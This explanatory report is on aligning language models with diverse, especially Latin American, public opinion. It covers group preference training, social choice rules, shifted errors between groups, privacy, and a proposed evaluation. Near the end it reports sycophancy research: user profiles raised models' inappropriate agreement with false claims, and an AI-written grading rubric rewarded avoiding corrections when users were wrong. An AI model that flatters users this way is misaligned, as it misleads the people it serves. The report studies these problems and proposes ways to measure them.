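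Developers can use separate rewards to train separate models, or train one model that takes the group as an input. Sorensen and colleagues describe a method of the second kind, Group Preference Optimization, in which an added module predicts a group's answers from a few examples. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists this method alongside rewards tailored to individual users. *MixDPO* (2026) adapts preference training to account for how strongly people prefer one reply to another.

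*PLURAL* offers a way to create group-specific data where few people have rated chatbots' answers. It starts with survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries. For each person, a language model turns sets of related answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the person's views and one that doesn't. This produces about 500,000 pairs of replies. Latin American researchers could do the same with the AmericasBarometer, whose respondents include many people who would never sign up to rate chatbots.

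Training a Llama model on one country's pairs at a time brought it 15.7 to 27.7 percent closer to the GLOBE scores of all five countries tested, including Brazil. People noticed the change less in Brazil than elsewhere. When 40 Brazilians compared replies from the trained and original models, there was an estimated 58 percent chance that they would call the trained model's more typical of Brazilian values, a result that could be luck. The estimates were 72 percent for India and 71 percent for Japan.

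Training a separate model for each country also failed to preserve most of the differences between countries. The five models retained only about 18 percent of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Training only on the preferred replies, without the rejected ones, raised this to 30 percent. A developer who trained one model for Guatemala and another for Uruguay could therefore end up with models that differ far less than Guatemalans and Uruguayans do.

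*CommunityBench* (2026) includes a test of whether models overlook disagreement within a community. In one task, models predict which option the community would prefer, and in another, they predict how preferences are distributed within it. A model that could predict only the majority view could pass the first task and fail the second.

### Combining groups that want different replies

A model with no information about the user still needs a default answer, so the developer has to combine the groups' preferences. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, offers several rules. Suppose that 60 percent of a country supports a redistributive policy and 40 percent opposes it, and that each group rates three possible replies from 0 to 10.

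| Reply | Supporters (60%) | Opponents (40%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the policy | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Set out both sides | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Argue against the policy | 0 | 10 | 4 |

A majority vote and the highest average rating both select the reply that argues for the policy. A rule that maximises the lowest group rating selects the reply that presents both sides. Zhang and colleagues list MaxMin-RLHF, a training method based on this rule, among existing social-choice methods.

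A drawback of protecting the worst-off group is that a group of 1 percent counts as much as one of 60 percent. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups, and dividing them by religion may favour a different reply from dividing them by income. Rules based on average ratings depend on how strongly people feel, which choices between pairs of replies don't directly measure. For example, if both groups rated the balanced reply at 7 instead of 5, it would also win on average rating.

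Rules for electing committees may be a better fit for a reply that presents several views. One of them is justified representation. If a reply has room for five points, this rule says that when at least a fifth of the public agrees on a point, at least one person in that group should support a point in the reply. The 18 percent of Peruvians who oppose strong policies against inequality would be just under that cutoff. With room for six points, the cutoff drops to about 17 percent and they would qualify.

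### Helping one group at another's expense

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* shows what can happen when developers train a model for its worst-served groups without protecting the others. The study, from September 2026, compared models' answers with survey answers from 63 groups of Americans, Slovaks and Chinese people, defined by country, sex, age and education. Each model rated how important God is in the life of a member of each group, on a scale from 1 to 10, 100 times per group. The study measured the distance between the model's answers and the group's survey answers, which equals one minus the alignment score.

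For Bielik-11B, a Polish model, the five worst-served groups were all American. The study trained the model on these groups' answers to 236 other WVS questions, leaving out everything about religion. Training took less than 15 minutes on a single chip. The model's distance from the groups on religion fell for all five, by 16.8 percent on average, so what it learned from other subjects carried over.

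Across the 58 groups that the training did not target, the distance did not change significantly overall, but it grew by 50.2 percent on average for Chinese groups and shrank by 10.4 percent for Slovak ones. The five worst-served groups after training were all Chinese people aged 50 or over, and four of the five were aged 65 or over.

The training pushed the model's answers up the scale for everyone. This improved the match with Americans and Slovaks, whose average answers are 6.7 and 6.4, but worsened it with Chinese people, whose average is 2.8. Training raised the worst-served group's distance from 0.365 to 0.439, so the model became worse by the worst-off rule.

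The same method had the opposite effect on Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. The five groups it served worst were Chinese, and training on their answers increased the model's average distance from them by 13.9 percent, while Americans in the other groups benefited. The study suggests that the model's size and earlier training may explain the difference, but it didn't test either.

The training data also left out disagreement within the group, because it included only the most common answer to each question. Training on answers sampled in proportion to how often people in the group gave them would at least preserve that information. The study also proposes penalising any training that harms other groups, but did not test this.

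Results for one question and three countries can't show how often training shifts errors from one group to another, but it could happen in Latin America. Training a model on devout Guatemalans, for example, might push its answers about religion up the scale for everyone, making them less accurate for Uruguayans.

### Stereotypes, privacy, small samples and flattery

Training by country can lead to stereotyping. A model that assumes every Guatemalan is devout would be wrong about many of them, and opinions on democracy vary far more within Latin American countries than between them. *PLURAL* acknowledges that defaulting to a country's average risks stereotyping users, but that ignoring national tendencies risks erasing real differences. Its human evaluation doesn't distinguish stereotypes from real differences, because participants judged which reply was more "typical" of their country, and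 a stereotype can seem typical.

A chatbot that knows a user's country can cite the right constitution and present the arguments people there make, including those of minorities, without guessing the user's own opinion. Assuming that a particular user holds the majority view is much harder to justify.

Finer groups would predict opinions better, but they create a privacy problem. A chatbot has to know or infer a user's religion and politics to answer, unprompted, as a conservative evangelical would. Collecting training data raises a similar concern. Contributors to Community Alignment were told to leave out names, addresses and other identifying details, but were also invited to discuss religion, family and politics. The median contributor completed 26 conversations, which together could reveal a lot about someone even without a name.

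Presenting several views requires no information about the user, which is a strong reason to make it the default. Users who want a particular standpoint can ask for it in the conversation, so the company doesn't need to keep a profile of them.

Small survey samples limit how finely researchers can divide the public into groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* excluded groups with fewer than ten respondents, but the confidence intervals for the smallest groups it kept were still about 0.30 wide, compared with less than 0.05 for groups of more than 300. Dividing Peru's 1,048 AmericasBarometer respondents by sex, four age bands and three education levels would leave an average of 44 people per group and a margin of error of about 15 points.

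The same study ranked groups by the lower end of their confidence intervals to avoid mistaking noise for a large error. This is sensible for choosing where to train, but it tends to pass over small groups, which may be the ones a model serves worst. Community Alignment has only about two Indigenous Brazilians, and no ranking can make up for that. Researchers would have to recruit more people from such groups.

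A model trained to respect users' values might simply flatter them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates flattery from reasonable agreement by counting agreement as inappropriate only when a claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. By that standard, a model can respect a user's faith without flattering them, but accepting their false statistic would be flattery.

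By that standard, collecting diverse preferences seems fairly safe. In Community Alignment, raters chose the more agreeable reply in 15.8 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 14.3 percent, a gap of 1.5 points, compared with 8.6 and 10.6 in two older datasets. When a user made an invalid moral claim, raters in one of the older datasets, Chatbot Arena, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these choices, so the effect on a finished chatbot is uncertain.

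Giving a model a profile of the user is riskier. Researchers tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user had little effect. The users were invented, so these figures measure how sensitive models are to profiles, and the rate of inappropriate agreement in real conversations could be quite different.

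Rules written for AI judges can encourage flattery too. In another of their experiments, a language model wrote grading instructions for "social harmony" that rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A developer who asked for respect towards Latin American culture could get similar instructions by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a request calls for correction. A pluralistic chatbot would need that limit, because people who disagree about how much the state should redistribute can still agree on how much it redistributes now.

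### A test for Latin America

Researchers could compare the same model before and after training to test whether training had narrowed the gap with public opinion without reducing the range of views in the model's answers. Brazil, Chile, Guatemala, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay would cover much of the region's variety, and including the United States would show whether the answers had become less American or just different. The twelve questions, three each on authority, redistribution, religion and trust, should be worded exactly as survey respondents heard them.

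The researchers would choose the groups before seeing any results. Each country might have six: people under 30, people over 60, people with higher education, people without it, people who call religion very important, and people who don't. Each group would need at least 100 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about ten points. Researchers could reach that number by combining survey rounds for questions on which opinion has been stable. They would have to recruit speakers of Quechua and K'iche' separately and interview them in those languages.

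Each model would then take three tests.

| Test | Prompt | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Range of views | The question alone, in the local language | Share of the positions held by at least 15 percent of the country that the reply presents fairly |
| Requested standpoint | The question and a group to answer for | Alignment score and spread of answers for each group |
| Flattery | A false claim, with and without a matching user profile | Rise in inappropriate agreement |

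People from each group should judge the range of views by reading the replies and saying whether their own position appears as they would state it. An AI judge could assess more replies once researchers had checked its judgments against the participants' judgments in each language. In Community Alignment, many contributors over 55 needed video calls to use the software, which suggests that older participants will need help too.

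Asking a model 12 questions from the standpoint of six groups in each of seven countries, with 100 repetitions, would produce 50,400 answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* collected 18,900 one-number answers from small models in about 49 minutes on one chip, so this part would take such a model a little over two hours. The training should leave out the test questions, and preferably one of the countries, so that the test can show whether the model has learned more than the survey's answers.

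The researchers should also decide in advance what counts as a failure. A strict rule would reject any training that lowered a group's alignment score by more than chance could explain, made the model's answers vary even less than real people's answers do, or noticeably increased flattery. Suppose a model scores 0.70 with each of two equal-sized groups, and training raises its score with one group to 0.95 but lowers its score with the other to 0.60. The model would fail under this rule, even though its average score rose to 0.775.
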